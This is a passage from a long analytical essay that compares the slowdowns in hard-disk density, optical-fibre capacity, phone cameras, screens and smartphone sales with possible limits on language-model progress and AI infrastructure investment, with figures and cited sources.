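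A material with a higher $K$ would keep the smaller grain stable. If the grain's volume is halved, $K$ has to double, but then writing the bit takes roughly twice the magnetic field, and the field a head can produce is limited. The other option is to keep the grains the same size and use fewer for each bit. The grains are irregular, so the edges of a bit are ragged, and the raggedness matters more with fewer grains. Going from 20 grains to 10 raises the noise relative to the signal by about 40%.

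Engineers understood this conflict well before it slowed them down. One early analysis predicted that grains could not shrink much below ten nanometres, and that progress would slow substantially once drives were ten to a hundred times denser. If density grew 40% a year, drives would reach that range in 7 to 14 years, so engineers could foresee the slowdown from the physics but could only roughly estimate its date.

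### Heat-assisted recording

Heat can also resolve the conflict, because a hot grain is easier to flip. In heat-assisted magnetic recording, or HAMR, a laser in the head warms a small spot on the platter for less than a nanosecond while the head writes. The spot then cools, and the grains become stable again. Manufacturers can therefore use smaller grains of a material that no head could write to without heating it.

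The idea behind heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) was clear long before the drives were ready. In October 2017 Seagate promised to have HAMR drives on the market by 2020, and its rival Western Digital promised drives using a different, microwave-based technique for 2019. Tom's Hardware later reported that Seagate at first supplied HAMR drives only inside its own storage systems or to selected customers. These drives and its rivals' new ones held at most 20 terabytes (TB, or 1,000 gigabytes) and stored data barely more densely than ordinary drives. The industry had expected the new techniques to produce 50 TB drives by the mid-2020s.

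HAMR became a general product in 2024, according to Maruccia's *Seagate is now shipping HAMR disk drives*. A second generation followed in March 2026, with up to 44 TB on ten platters. The first generation held about 3 TB per platter and the second holds 4.4 TB, so density has recently grown by about a fifth a year, which is twice the rate of the slow years and half the old rate. This growth may not last. TechSpot's *Seagate aims to launch 50TB HAMR hard drives in 2027* (2026) reports that customer testing of the 50 TB drives is planned for late 2027, and going from 44 to 50 TB in that time would be growth of less than 10% a year. Blocks and Files' *Seagate HAMRs out production deal for 44TB Mozaic4+ drives with hyperscaler* (2026) reports that Seagate plans to reach 10 TB per platter.

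In the meantime manufacturers found other ways to raise capacity without making the bits smaller. They fitted more platters into each drive and overlapped the tracks on each platter like roof shingles, which saves space but makes overwriting old data slow. Western Digital used overlapping tracks in a 40 TB drive without HAMR. *Seagate begins shipping 44TB hard drives with HAMR tech to data centers* (Tom's Hardware) compares that drive with Seagate's 44 TB one. After years of work on lasers, HAMR's lead over a refined version of the old technique was only 10%. In slides for a talk about tape storage, Lantz (2024) wrote that disk scaling "has stagnated". Lantz works for IBM, which sells tape systems, but the growth rates support the remark.

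### Kryder's forecast for 2020

In 2009 Kryder and Chang Soo Kim of Carnegie Mellon University compared disks with 13 technologies that might replace them. They calculated that if disks kept improving at the same pace, a 2.5-inch drive with two platters would store more than 14 TB and cost about $40 in 2020, according to *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), an article about their study. A typical drive in 2009 held 500 gigabytes (GB) and cost about $100.

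Capacity would grow 28-fold in 11 years, or 35% a year. The drive would also become cheaper, so storage per dollar would grow 70-fold, or 47% a year.

In 2020 the densest 2.5-inch platters held 1 TB, so a drive with two of them held 2 TB, a seventh of the forecast. That is growth of 13% a year from the 500 GB drive. The Register (2014) had already dismissed the forecast as out of reach in November 2014, when such platters held between 500 and 667 GB. To meet the forecast, the capacity of even the best platters would have had to grow by 48% a year from then on.

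The 2.5-inch drive has hardly advanced since, because manufacturers now put their best techniques into larger 3.5-inch drives for data centres. Kryder and Kim's figures imply that a 2.5-inch platter would hold 7 TB in 2020, but even the best 3.5-inch platter of 2026 holds 4.4 TB.

Prices fell short too. Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs*, from August 2026, gives recent prices for a 30 TB data-centre disk:

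| | Typical drive, 2009 | Forecast for 2020 | 30 TB drive, mid-2025 | 30 TB drive, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $100 | $40 | $495 | $1,216 |
| Price per TB | $200 | $2.86 | $16.50 | $40.53 |
| Yearly growth in storage per dollar since 2009 | | 47% | 17% | 10% |

The growth rates are approximate because the drives are of different kinds, but the gap is too large to be explained by this difference. Five years after the forecast date, a terabyte still cost almost six times what Kryder and Kim had calculated.

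Kryder and Kim's main conclusion, which surprised Kryder, was that disks would remain much cheaper per terabyte than any competitor. Disks were still far cheaper in 2025, but not for the reason they gave. They thought flash memory would reach its technical limits before 2020 and so fail to replace disks, but manufacturers got past those limits by stacking the memory cells in layers. Disks improved far more slowly than Kryder and Kim assumed, but they kept their lead in price because flash didn't become cheaper fast enough to overtake them.

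### How flash replaced disks for many users

Flash memory stores data as electric charge in cells on a chip. It has no moving parts, so it is faster than a disk, uses less power and survives being dropped. Apple chose it for the iPod Nano in 2005, and smartphones and then laptops also adopted it. Manufacturers had made disks as small as 0.85 inches across for pocket devices, but all sizes below 2.5 inches are now obsolete. Disk shipments peaked in 2010 and then fell by 9% a year, according to theCUBE Research.

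Flash did not bring back the old rate of price improvement after Kryder's law failed. Someone who bought a laptop in 2020 had good reason not to notice, because it started faster and ran longer on its battery than its predecessor. In 2009, flash cost almost $2,000 per terabyte, nearly ten times as much as disk. By mid-2025, a 30 TB flash drive cost $3,460, or about $115 per terabyte, which was seven times the price of disk. Flash storage per dollar had thus grown by about 19% a year, only slightly faster than disk storage per dollar and less than half as fast as Kryder and Kim had assumed for disks.

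Flash succeeded because many people cared more about speed, size and sturdiness than about the price per byte. Companies that store enormous amounts of data need cheap storage, so flash did not replace disks for them. Western Digital claimed in 2025 that 81% of the installed storage capacity in data centres was still on disk. These customers had to accept the slower rate. Flash may even have slowed the development of disks, because it took away sales of home-computer disks, which had helped pay for the data-centre drives that came a few years later.

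### The memory shortage of 2026

The price of storage kept falling until 2025, though more slowly than before. Then it rose steeply, along with the price of DRAM, the working memory a computer uses while it runs. Demand from AI caused the increases, as companies built data centres for language models and also ordered memory for ordinary servers. Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026) reports that contract prices for standard DRAM rose by 45–50% in the last quarter of 2025, and that the research firm TrendForce expected them to rise a further 90–95% in the next quarter.

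A gigabit of DRAM had once cost 20 to 30 cents. By November 2026 it cost about $2, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. This was roughly double the peak of the previous boom, in 2018, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Global DRAM revenue had risen 369% in a year. Flash shipments grew by 14% in a year while revenue grew by almost 400%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint cited in Multiplayer.it's *Memorie NAND, ricavi quintuplicati in un anno*, so the average price per bit must have more than quadrupled.

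Disks became scarce as well. A 30 TB disk cost two and a half times as much in August 2026 as a year before, and Seagate and Western Digital had sold all the data-centre drives they could make through 2027. Flash prices rose even faster, to 18.6 times the price of disk. The year before, Seagate's technology chief had put the ratio at between five and ten and thought it unlikely to change for a decade. The August prices come from an index by VDURA, which sells systems that combine flash and disks and so benefits when flash looks expensive. VDURA has also revised one of its earlier prices upwards by 60%. Still, Counterpoint's figures show a similar rise in prices.

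Wright's law describes the cost of making a product, but during a shortage the price can rise far above that cost, even if manufacturing hasn't become more expensive. Samsung, the largest DRAM maker, reported a record profit. High profits normally attract new production until prices fall, but memory factories take years to build. TechRadar reports that suppliers expect tight supply into 2028 and beyond, and UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in the third quarter of 2026* reports that most new flash capacity will arrive in 2029 or later. One standard flash price had risen for 21 months in a row before it levelled off in October 2026.

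The switch to HAMR made the shortage of disks worse. ChannelNews' *Les disques durs entrent à leur tour dans une période de pénurie* (2026) relays TrendForce's observation that the switch limits how quickly manufacturers can raise output. HAMR was therefore helping to raise the price of a byte in the short run, though it should eventually lower it.

The shortage also changes how much computing power a budget buys. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory and flash will take 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total spending rises by half. That would leave about 9% less for everything else, including processors and buildings. The 2027 share depends on prices that nobody knows yet, but estimates of future training compute based on announced budgets need to account for how much of the money will go to more expensive memory.

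The history of disks suggests that language model pretraining could stall without most users noticing, if another kind of training gives them what they want, as flash did for laptop users. Forecasters who count on a replacement should allow for delay even when its principle is well understood, since HAMR reached general sale four years after Seagate's promised date and has not restored the old growth rate. The price of using a language model could likewise rise for a few years while the underlying technology improves. But the history of disks can't be used to estimate how close language models are to a limit, because the limit on disks came from the magnetism of small grains, and nothing in the training of a language model corresponds to it.

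## Network bandwidth

Network growth can mean growth in the amount of data that one optical fibre can carry, the speed of a home connection, or the total traffic from all users. The three grew at different rates. In the late 1990s investors greatly overestimated the growth of traffic just as engineers were multiplying the capacity of fibre, and many telecommunications companies went bankrupt.

An optical fibre is a thread of very clear glass that carries data as laser light. Between the 1970s and 2016, the data rate of a single fibre grew by a factor of 10 million, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. The journalist Jeff Hecht proposed calling this growth Keck's law, after Donald Keck of the glass maker Corning, whose work in the early 1970s made the glass much clearer.

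Nielsen's law is that a high-end user's connection speed grows by 50% a year. Jakob Nielsen, a web usability specialist, proposed it in 1998. According to CircleID's *Nielsen's Law of Internet Bandwidth* (2019), he measured growth of 53% a year from 1984, when he used a 300-bit-per-second modem, to 1998, and 49% a year over the next decade. His measurements covered himself and other heavy users. Average British download speeds rose from 3.6 to 36.2 megabits per second between 2008 and 2016, according to the regulator's figures in *Broadband Speeds, 2 Years Later*. That is a tenfold increase in eight years, or 33% a year, whereas growth at the rate of Nielsen's law would have been 26-fold. Network companies use the law to forecast speeds, as CableLabs' *Keeping Pace with Nielsen's Law* (2016) notes, so the fastest connections on sale may follow it partly because the industry plans for them.

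Internet traffic depends on how many people are online and what they do there. It roughly doubled every year in the United States in the late 1990s, but by 2016 worldwide traffic was growing by only about 22% a year, according to Physics Today's *Internet data growth faces larger bandwidth bottlenecks* (2016).

### How fibre capacity grew and why it is flattening

Even very clear glass absorbs some light. A fibre loses 0.2 decibels per kilometre at the best wavelengths, so about a fortieth of the light remains after 80 kilometres. Early systems had to convert the signal to electricity every few tens of kilometres and send it out again with a new laser. In the 1990s carriers began using amplifiers made from short lengths of fibre containing a trace of erbium. A second laser feeds energy to the erbium, which passes it on to the signal as more light.

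An erbium amplifier strengthens many wavelengths at once, so carriers could send light from scores of lasers down one fibre. Each laser had a slightly different colour and carried its own stream of data, and a device that works like a prism separated the colours at the far end. Around 2010 carriers added coherent detection. Earlier systems had switched the light on and off to represent single bits. A coherent system varies the strength and the phase of the light wave (the position of its peaks and troughs), so each signal can represent several bits. By 2016 a typical fibre carried 100 gigabits per second on each of 80 wavelengths, or 8 terabits per second in total.

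Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories published the formula that limits this growth in 1948. If a channel uses a range of frequencies $B$, and the signal has power $S$ against noise of power $N$, its capacity is at most

$$C = B \log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right)$$

If the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise, the channel can carry up to 6.7 bits per second for each hertz of frequency range. Doubling the signal power raises this to 7.7, a gain of 15%, and doubling the capacity takes about a hundred times the power. Doubling the frequency range $B$ doubles the capacity, because $B$ is outside the logarithm. This is why adding wavelengths helped so much until they filled the range that erbium amplifies well.

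Glass adds a further problem, because strong light changes the way the fibre transmits light, and the wavelengths distort one another. The distortion acts like noise. In a common approximation it grows with the cube of the power $P$, so the ratio of signal to noise becomes

$$\frac{S}{N} = \frac{P}{N_0 + \eta P^3}$$

where $N_0$ is the noise from the amplifiers and $\eta$ depends on the fibre. The ratio rises with power at first, peaks when the distortion is half the amplifier noise, and then falls. René-Jean Essiambre of Bell Labs and his colleagues calculated the resulting limit for particular networks and concluded that modern coherent systems were quite close to it. Better glass helps little, again because of the logarithm. David Richardson of the University of Southampton told Communications of the ACM that a hollow fibre with a thousandth of the distortion might carry three times as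 much.

Growth in fibre capacity was slowing well before coherent systems neared the limit. *Capacity Trends and Limits of Optical Communication Networks* (2012) reports that the capacity of a fibre rose 1,000-fold in its first two decades of use and tenfold in the third, so annual growth fell from about 41% to 26%. According to Gazettabyte's *How scaling optical networks is soon to change*, the optical component maker Lumentum now argues that the era of coherent transmission in its present form is ending.

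Carriers can still increase total capacity by laying more fibres or using more than one core in each, but the energy per bit no longer falls as it did. Andrew Ellis of Aston University points out that each past generation of equipment gave four times the performance for twice the energy, which halved the energy per bit. A second fibre with its own amplifiers doubles both the capacity and the energy.

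*Capacity Trends and Limits of Optical Communication Networks* predicted a shortage within a decade, assuming that traffic would grow a hundredfold in that time, or 58% a year. Gazettabyte reports that the research firm TeleGeography put growth in 2023 at 25 to 45% a year, depending on the region. At those rates, traffic would grow 9-fold to 41-fold in a decade. The paper was about right on the limit but overestimated demand.

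### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

A much larger overestimate had guided investment in the late 1990s. In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce claimed in a report, on thin evidence, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. *Words Matter* (2003), a blog post, traced the citation to a telephone interview with someone at the market research firm J.D. Power. *off-topic* (Odlyzko, 2010), a message to a mailing list of network engineers, points to another of the report's references, a supplier's document that credited Mike O'Dell of the internet provider UUNET.

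Commerce officials repeated the claim in many speeches. In late 2000, James Crowe, the head of the fibre company Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that this proved the supply of fibre could not meet demand.

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T's research laboratory, had been collecting what traffic figures he could find. According to Odlyzko, in *Internet growth*, traffic on the main US networks had doubled about once a year since early 1997. The faster rate had been real, but only for a short time in 1995 and 1996. Most providers kept their figures secret, so by "doubling" Odlyzko meant anything from 70 to 150% growth a year. RHK, a consulting firm, estimated 200%. The difference between these rates becomes enormous over four years:

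| Growth of internet traffic | In one year | In four years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 100 days (the popular claim) | 12.6-fold | about 25,000-fold |
| 200% a year (RHK) | 3-fold | 81-fold |
| Doubling every year (Odlyzko) | 2-fold | 16-fold |

Anyone could have used public numbers to check the popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. The internet backbone carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. Odlyzko calculated that if this traffic had doubled every three months until the end of 2000, 500 million users, a generous estimate, would each have averaged 1.5 megabits per second around the clock. Most users had modems limited to 28 kilobits per second and were online for less than an hour a day.

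Some investors believed that new capacity would create its own demand. Odlyzko found a good test of this in the link between Switzerland's academic network and the United States. The network tripled the capacity of this badly congested link in December 1998, but traffic growth sped up only slightly and briefly. From 1996 to early 2001, traffic rose by a steady 88% a year while capacity rose by 165%.

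Investors also applied the internet's growth rate to the whole long-distance network, though the internet was a small part of it. The shares and growth rates in Odlyzko, in *What caused the telecom crash*, make it possible to work out total demand from the end of 1997 to the end of 2001:

| Use of US long-distance networks | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Size four years later (1997 total = 100) |
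|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Private data lines | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Voice | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Total | 100% | | 399 |

Demand grew about fourfold over these four years, while potential capacity grew about 500-fold. Carriers increased the miles of long-distance fibre fivefold, and better equipment for combining wavelengths raised the capacity of each fibre a hundredfold. Crowe's conclusion followed from the mistaken premise that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. At that rate, total demand would have grown about 2,500-fold, and even a 500-fold increase in capacity would have been too little.

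### The bankruptcies and what happened to the fibre

US investment in communications equipment more than doubled, from about $62 billion a year at the start of 1996 to over $135 billion at the end of 2000, according to Lidovky.cz's *Svět zaplněný AI se může zhroutit stejně jako internetová bublina*, a Czech opinion article. Then the price of bandwidth collapsed, and companies that had borrowed to build networks could not pay their debts. Banyan Hill's *The $2 Trillion Case for an AI Bubble*, an investment newsletter, counts 23 bankruptcies and $2 trillion in lost market value by 2002. Traffic and the total revenue of telecommunications service companies kept growing throughout.

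Global Crossing, which owned undersea cables and went bankrupt in early 2002, had correctly planned for demand to double each year. But it wrongly expected that competitors would find it hard to get cable, ships and permits. Many competitors, encouraged by the popular claim about traffic, did get them, and their cables drove down the price.

Some of the unused fibre later carried streaming video and cloud computing. Traffic went on doubling every two years or less, and within a few years the busiest routes needed more capacity. A carrier could put a spare fibre to use by adding an amplifier every 80 kilometres or so. But as late as 2016, Geoff Bennett of the equipment maker Infinera said there was still plenty of unlit fibre left from the boom. Some of it may never be used, because newer fibre is better. Carriers did pull newer fibre through empty ducts laid during the boom, so in places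 the ducts stayed useful longer than the old fibre.

### Why faster connections still have delays

Bandwidth is the amount of data that arrives each second, and latency is the delay before it arrives. Patterson (2004) found that over 20 to 25 years, bandwidth in processors, memory, networks and disks improved 120-fold to 2,200-fold, while latency improved only 4-fold to 20-fold. His rule of thumb was that latency improves by a factor of 1.4 at most in the time bandwidth doubles.

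The speed of light limits how much the delay on a long connection can be reduced. Light travels through glass at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a message from London to New York and its reply, about 5,600 kilometres each way, take at least 56 milliseconds. Better lasers or amplifiers will not shorten this. A hollow fibre, in which light travels at nearly its full speed, could cut it by about a third.

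Suppose loading a web page takes 20 such round trips, one after another, and 2 megabytes of data. The round trips take 1.1 seconds. The data takes another 0.8 seconds at 20 megabits per second, or 0.08 seconds at 200 megabits per second. A connection with ten times the bandwidth loads the page only 1.6 times as fast, as Amdahl's law predicts. Cloudflare's *Making home Internet faster has little to do with "speed"* (2023) argues that people give bandwidth too much weight when they choose home connections. Engineers can often avoid the delay by keeping copies of popular pages near users, but this does not help with a live conversation.

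### Comparing fibre with AI data centres

Six of the largest data-centre companies are on track to spend more than $700 billion on computing infrastructure in 2026, about twice their 2025 record, according to *MIT Technology Review Says Computing's Easy Gains Are Ending* (2026). Many commentators compare this with the fibre boom. The Los Angeles Times' *Winston Feng Explains Why Today's Neoclouds Look Like the Fiber Builders* (2026), a sponsored article about an investor, applies the comparison to "neoclouds", companies that borrow heavily to buy AI chips and rent them out. It reports that one owes about $35 billion. On this view, the technology will succeed, but many of those who paid for it will lose their money. Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, adds that a crash could let utilities and infrastructure funds buy assets cheaply.

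Those assets would age differently from fibre. Fibre laid in 2000 became more useful when someone attached better equipment to its ends, and an AI chip is more like that equipment. If the trends that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured in Nvidia's chips continue, a chip bought today will compete in five years with chips that do almost five times as much 16-bit arithmetic per dollar and about nine times as much per watt. Unless computing power is still scarce, its owner might then struggle to earn enough from it to pay for its electricity. Buildings and power connections last much longer, so they are more likely to be the equivalent of the fibre ducts. According to Lidovky.cz, companies lease data centres for 10 to 30 years and will have to replace the chips inside several times.

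Efficiency could also reduce the need for new chips, as it reduced the need for new fibre. Lidovky.cz gives the example of AI use growing tenfold while chips become five times as powerful and models need half as much computation for the same work. The number of chips needed would then stay the same, since 10/(5 × 2) = 1. But owners of idle fibre could only sell more of the same bandwidth, whereas a developer with idle chips can use them to train a better model or let existing models compute for longer. The value of this extra computation depends on the return on inputs.

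The best evidence on overbuilding would be the share of installed AI chips doing work that customers pay for, but companies rarely publish it. Memory and disks are in short supply because data-centre builders want more hardware than suppliers can make. This shortage is weak evidence of demand from final users, since fibre companies were also buying eagerly in 2000. A network operator writes in TelecomTalk's *Notes From the Base Layer* that much of the announced data-centre capacity is still in planning, financing or early construction. Slow construction makes a sudden glut less likely and gives investors time to notice if demand falls short.

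The fibre boom suggests that a crash in AI investment would not show that the technology had stopped working, though it could slow progress by leaving developers with less money for compute. It also shows the risk of extrapolating from a brief period of very fast growth, since the claim about traffic began as a fairly accurate description of 1995 and 1996. The limit on fibre has no known equivalent for language models, because Shannon proved how much data a channel can carry and nobody has proved a similar limit on how capable a model can become. Shannon's formula, in which capacity grows roughly with the logarithm of signal power, does resemble Altman's rule that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources. Fibre engineers avoided these diminishing returns for decades by adding wavelengths instead of power, so poor returns on one input need not stop progress in language models if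 developers can find another input to increase.

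## Camera sensors, displays and smartphones

Phone cameras, like optical fibres, reached diminishing returns on one input and then improved by using another. Manufacturers added pixels until lenses could not capture enough detail for more to help, and then they turned to software. Screen resolution improved more slowly because it was close to the finest detail an eye can see. Phone sales stopped growing once most people who wanted a phone had one.

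### Pixel counts and the lens

A camera sensor is a grid of light detectors, each of which usually supplies one pixel of the picture. The first iPhone, in 2007, had a two-megapixel camera (two million pixels). Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues (2021), in *Mobile Computational Photography*, call it far inferior to almost any compact camera of similar price. Samsung's Galaxy S24 Ultra of 2024 had 200 megapixels, a hundredfold increase in 17 years. That is a doubling every 2.6 years, not much slower than Moore's law. But in the photography forum thread *Sensor Size, Diffraction, and Resolvable Megapixels*, Sqrt2 asked whether such a phone can use all its pixels.

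Light spreads out when it passes through an opening, so even a perfect lens turns a point of light into a small disc. The width of this blur spot is

$$d = 2.44\,\lambda N$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength and $N$ is the f-number, the lens's focal length divided by the width of its opening. For green light of 0.55 micrometres and a lens at f/1.8, $d$ is 2.44 × 0.55 × 1.8, or about 2.4 micrometres. That is more than three times the width of a 0.7-micrometre pixel. Real lenses do worse, because Edmund Optics' *Limitations on Resolution and Contrast the Airy Disk* treats such figures as a theoretical minimum, before any flaws in design or manufacture.

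Two points of light become hard to tell apart when their centres are closer than half the width of the spot, here 1.2 micrometres. According to lecture slides from the University of Illinois, diffraction, the spreading of light, limits a camera once its pixels are closer together than this. In *Diffraction, Optimum Aperture, and Defocus*, the camera-testing firm Imatest relaxes its requirements for test charts when pixels are smaller than roughly 1.2 micrometres, because the lens cannot deliver the sharpness that the pixel count implies.

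Delbracio and colleagues give 5 by 4 millimetres as a typical size for a phone's sensor. A sensor that size holds about 14 million pixels 1.2 micrometres wide. Shrinking the pixels to 0.7 micrometres raises the count to 41 million, but the lens still blurs together the same neighbouring points. The blur limits detail gradually, so smaller pixels can record some faint extra detail. They also help with colour, because each pixel measures only red, green or blue.

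Engineers could shrink the blur spot by widening the lens, but wide lenses distort the image in other ways. They could also use a larger sensor, but it needs a longer focal length to capture the same view, and thin phones have little room for that. According to Android Authority, leading manufacturers held pixel counts down to reduce the problem after Nokia released the Lumia 1020, a 2013 phone with a large 41-megapixel sensor. Counts later rose again, but phones often merge neighbouring pixels. A 108-megapixel sensor that merges its 0.7-micrometre pixels in blocks of nine produces a 12-megapixel picture. Each block is 2.1 micrometres wide, almost the width of the blur spot.

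Few people need more than 12 megapixels. A 6.2-inch screen needs an estimated 2,000 by 1,000 pixels at most to look sharp, according to notes on the review article *Smartphone Imaging Technology and its Applications*. A 12-megapixel picture has six times as many, which leaves plenty for enlarging part of it.

### Combining several exposures

Phone cameras also suffered from a shortage of light. By the rough comparison of Delbracio and colleagues, a phone's small lens opening collects about a hundredth of the light that a DSLR (a larger camera with interchangeable lenses) collects. Light arrives as separate photons at random moments. If a pixel collects $n$ photons on average, the count varies by about $\sqrt{n}$, so the ratio of signal to noise is

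$$\frac{n}{\sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{n}$$

A pixel that collects 10,000 photons has a signal-to-noise ratio of 100. With a hundredth of the light, the ratio falls to 10 and the picture looks grainy.

But a good phone had about a hundred times the computing power of a DSLR. Engineers used it for burst photography, in which the phone takes several pictures milliseconds apart, aligns them and merges them into one. Together, $m$ pictures collect $m$ times as many photons as one, so averaging them improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of $\sqrt{m}$. Nine pictures triple it. Matching the DSLR would take a hundred pictures, and people and hands move while the phone takes them. *Iterative Residual CNNs for Burst Photography Applications* (2018) identifies this movement as the reason the pictures in a burst never show exactly the same scene.

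*Computational Long Exposure Mobile Photography* (2023) credits Hasinoff and colleagues with a 2016 system that merges deliberately under-exposed pictures. The short exposures keep bright areas such as the sky from overwhelming the sensor, and merging them reduces noise in the shadows. Wronski and colleagues developed a 2019 method that also improved detail. For very dark scenes, Liba and colleagues had the phone measure movement before choosing how many pictures to take and how long to expose each one.

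Makers of standalone cameras had room for bigger lenses and sensors, and relied on these for most of their improvements. Their software stayed fairly simple. Phone makers had to improve their software because the thin case left them little else to improve.

### Screens and the limit of sight

A person with standard "20/20" vision can separate details one arcminute, or a sixtieth of a degree, apart. At 30 centimetres from the eye, one arcminute spans 0.0873 millimetres, which is the width of a pixel on a display with about 291 pixels per inch. By this standard, a higher density makes no visible difference at that distance.

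The first iPhone had 163 pixels per inch. Apple doubled this to 326 in three years, with the iPhone 4 in 2010, while people could easily see the improvement. Density rose by another 40% over the next seven years, to 458 with the iPhone X in 2017. It has barely changed since, and Apple's main models of 2025 had 460.

Better screens also increased demand for better cameras. Delbracio and colleagues describe 2010 as the year when sharp screens and faster mobile networks made photographs worth viewing and sharing on a phone. Manufacturers then had a strong reason to improve the pictures.

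The one-arcminute standard probably underestimates what people can see. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, mounted a screen on rails and moved it towards and away from 18 observers, so they could vary the pixels per degree of vision smoothly without resizing the image in software. On average, the observers could detect fine stripes in black and white at up to 94 pixels per degree, compared with the 60 that one arcminute implies, and some reached 120. Tests with text gave similar results.

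| Standard | Pixels per degree | Pixels per inch at 30 cm | Pixels needed for the same screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One arcminute | 60 | 291 | 1 |
| Average observer | 94 | 456 | 2.5 times as many |
| Sharpest observers | 120 | 582 | 4 times as many |

The figures for the sharpest eyes are uncertain because there were only 18 observers. But the average fits the iPhone well, since the phone's pixel density stopped rising at almost exactly 456 pixels per inch. That may be a coincidence, because Apple also had to consider cost and power.

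The limit depends on how people use the screen. Ashraf and colleagues find little benefit in an 8K television, which has four times the pixels of a 4K one, for anyone sitting further away than 1.3 times the height of the screen. A virtual-reality headset needs a far higher pixel density than a phone because its screen sits close to the eyes behind magnifying lenses. Filling a view 100 degrees wide at 94 pixels per degree would take 9,400 pixels across for each eye.

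### Phone sales and batteries

Smartphone shipments peaked at roughly 1.5 billion a year in the mid-2010s and were about 15% lower, at 1.27 billion, in 2025. With fewer first-time buyers left, sales came to depend on how often owners replaced their phones. If four billion owners replace their phones every four years instead of every three, annual sales fall from 1.33 billion to one billion. A small loss of interest in new models can therefore cut sales heavily even if nobody stops using a phone.

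The much steeper fall of 2026 had a different cause. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports 255.3 million phones shipped in the third quarter, the largest yearly decline for any quarter on record. IDC, a market research firm, blames the price of memory, which had risen about 350% in a year. Owners were keeping their phones longer because new ones cost more. Counterpoint separately found a 20% fall and that owners were keeping their phones longer, according to The Indian Express' *Global smartphone shipments record worst third quarter in 14 years* (2026).

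IDC expects the decline to continue, according to Mediasat's *IDC* (2026) and Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*:

| | 2025 | 2026 (estimate) | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Average price | about $455 | $586 | $682 |
| Phones under $200 | 533 million | 285 million | 180 million |

The cheapest phones are affected most because memory makes up more of their cost. In the third quarter, Apple's shipments fell by 4.0% and Xiaomi's by 29.2%, according to IT-Online's *Smartphone shipments tank, with worse to come* (2026). In December 2025, IDC expected smartphone shipments to fall by 0.9% in 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *Component shortage, product delays to dent smartphone industry growth in 2026* (2025). A year later, IDC estimated a fall of 14%.

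Batteries have limited phones for much longer than memory prices have. Sony's first lithium-ion cells, in 1991, stored around 200 watt-hours per litre, and good phone cells now store around 700. Energy density has therefore grown by less than 4% a year, doubling about every 19 years. Transistor counts that doubled every two years would have grown more than 100,000-fold over the same period.

A smaller transistor still works, because it only has to switch a signal. A battery stores energy by moving lithium ions between two materials, and each material can hold only a limited number of ions. Engineers can increase capacity by improving the materials, but not by making everything smaller.

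More efficient processors make up for some of this, but Amdahl's law limits the gain. Suppose the processor uses 30% of a phone's power and the screen, radio and other parts use the rest. Doubling the processor's efficiency would make the battery last 1/(0.7 + 0.15) ≈ 1.18 times as long. A processor that used no power at all would make it last only 1.43 times as long.

### Whether language models have a ceiling of usefulness

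Raising a phone screen's resolution stops helping the user once the pixels are too small to see. Chat may have a similar limit. If two language models both answer a simple question well, the user has little reason to care which would do better on a hard one.

Sam Altman of OpenAI made roughly this argument in August 2025, soon after GPT-5's release. He told reporters that "the models have already saturated the chat use case," according to TechRepublic's *Sam Altman Is Already Talking About GPT-6*. VKTR reports that in late 2025, after GPT-5.2, he said consumers did not mainly want "more IQ" but enterprises still did.

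Some of what happened around GPT-5 supports him. The model beat its predecessors on several benchmarks, but some users found it impersonal, and OpenAI restored an older model for some subscribers. Those users cared more about tone than about the measured improvement. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) also reports that OpenAI built GPT-5 from a fast model for ordinary questions and a reasoning model for harder ones, with a router choosing between them. This design makes sense only if many questions do not need the stronger model.

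Gary Marcus went further, telling the New Yorker in 2025 that he did not hear many companies calling that year's models much more useful than those of 2024, according to Futurism. If that was generally true, the ceiling applied to business use as well as chat. But this is one critic's impression, and Altman had reasons to change the subject after a troubled launch. A blind test, in which users compare answers without knowing which model produced them, would be better evidence than either man's remarks.

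The argument against a general ceiling is that small improvements add up over a long task. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, the model gets each step right with probability $p$, and one mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is then $p^n$:

| Chance of getting each step right | One step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 90% | 37% |

Someone who asks single questions would hardly notice the difference between these two models, but on a hundred-step job one usually fails and the other usually succeeds. The figures are only an illustration, since real models can catch some of their own mistakes, but they show how chat could seem to have little room left to improve while models were quickly getting better at harder work.

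OpenAI's plans follow this reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shifts focus to GPT-6 after the rocky rollout* describes a bet on agents, systems that carry out complex tasks over long periods. At the launch of GPT-5, Altman also claimed that "orders of magnitude more gains" lay ahead, though they would require enormous computing power. Models' time horizons, the length of task they can complete at a stated success rate, kept growing through 2025 and into 2026, which is stronger evidence than a company's plans.

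The comparison with screens also fails because an answer can be better without the user noticing, whereas screen detail that nobody can see has no value. Someone who asks about the dose of a medicine may be equally satisfied with a right answer and a confident wrong one. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that chat has no room to improve. However, a developer may struggle to charge for accuracy that customers can't detect.

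If most chat users are content, developers will need to earn more of the money for larger models from businesses with difficult work. Phone makers faced a similar problem when owners began replacing their phones less often and no new use required a much better phone. Long tasks could require much better language models, as headsets require much better screens. The value of these tasks will depend partly on how quickly someone can check the finished work.

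## Chip design, software and drug research: when checking became the slow step

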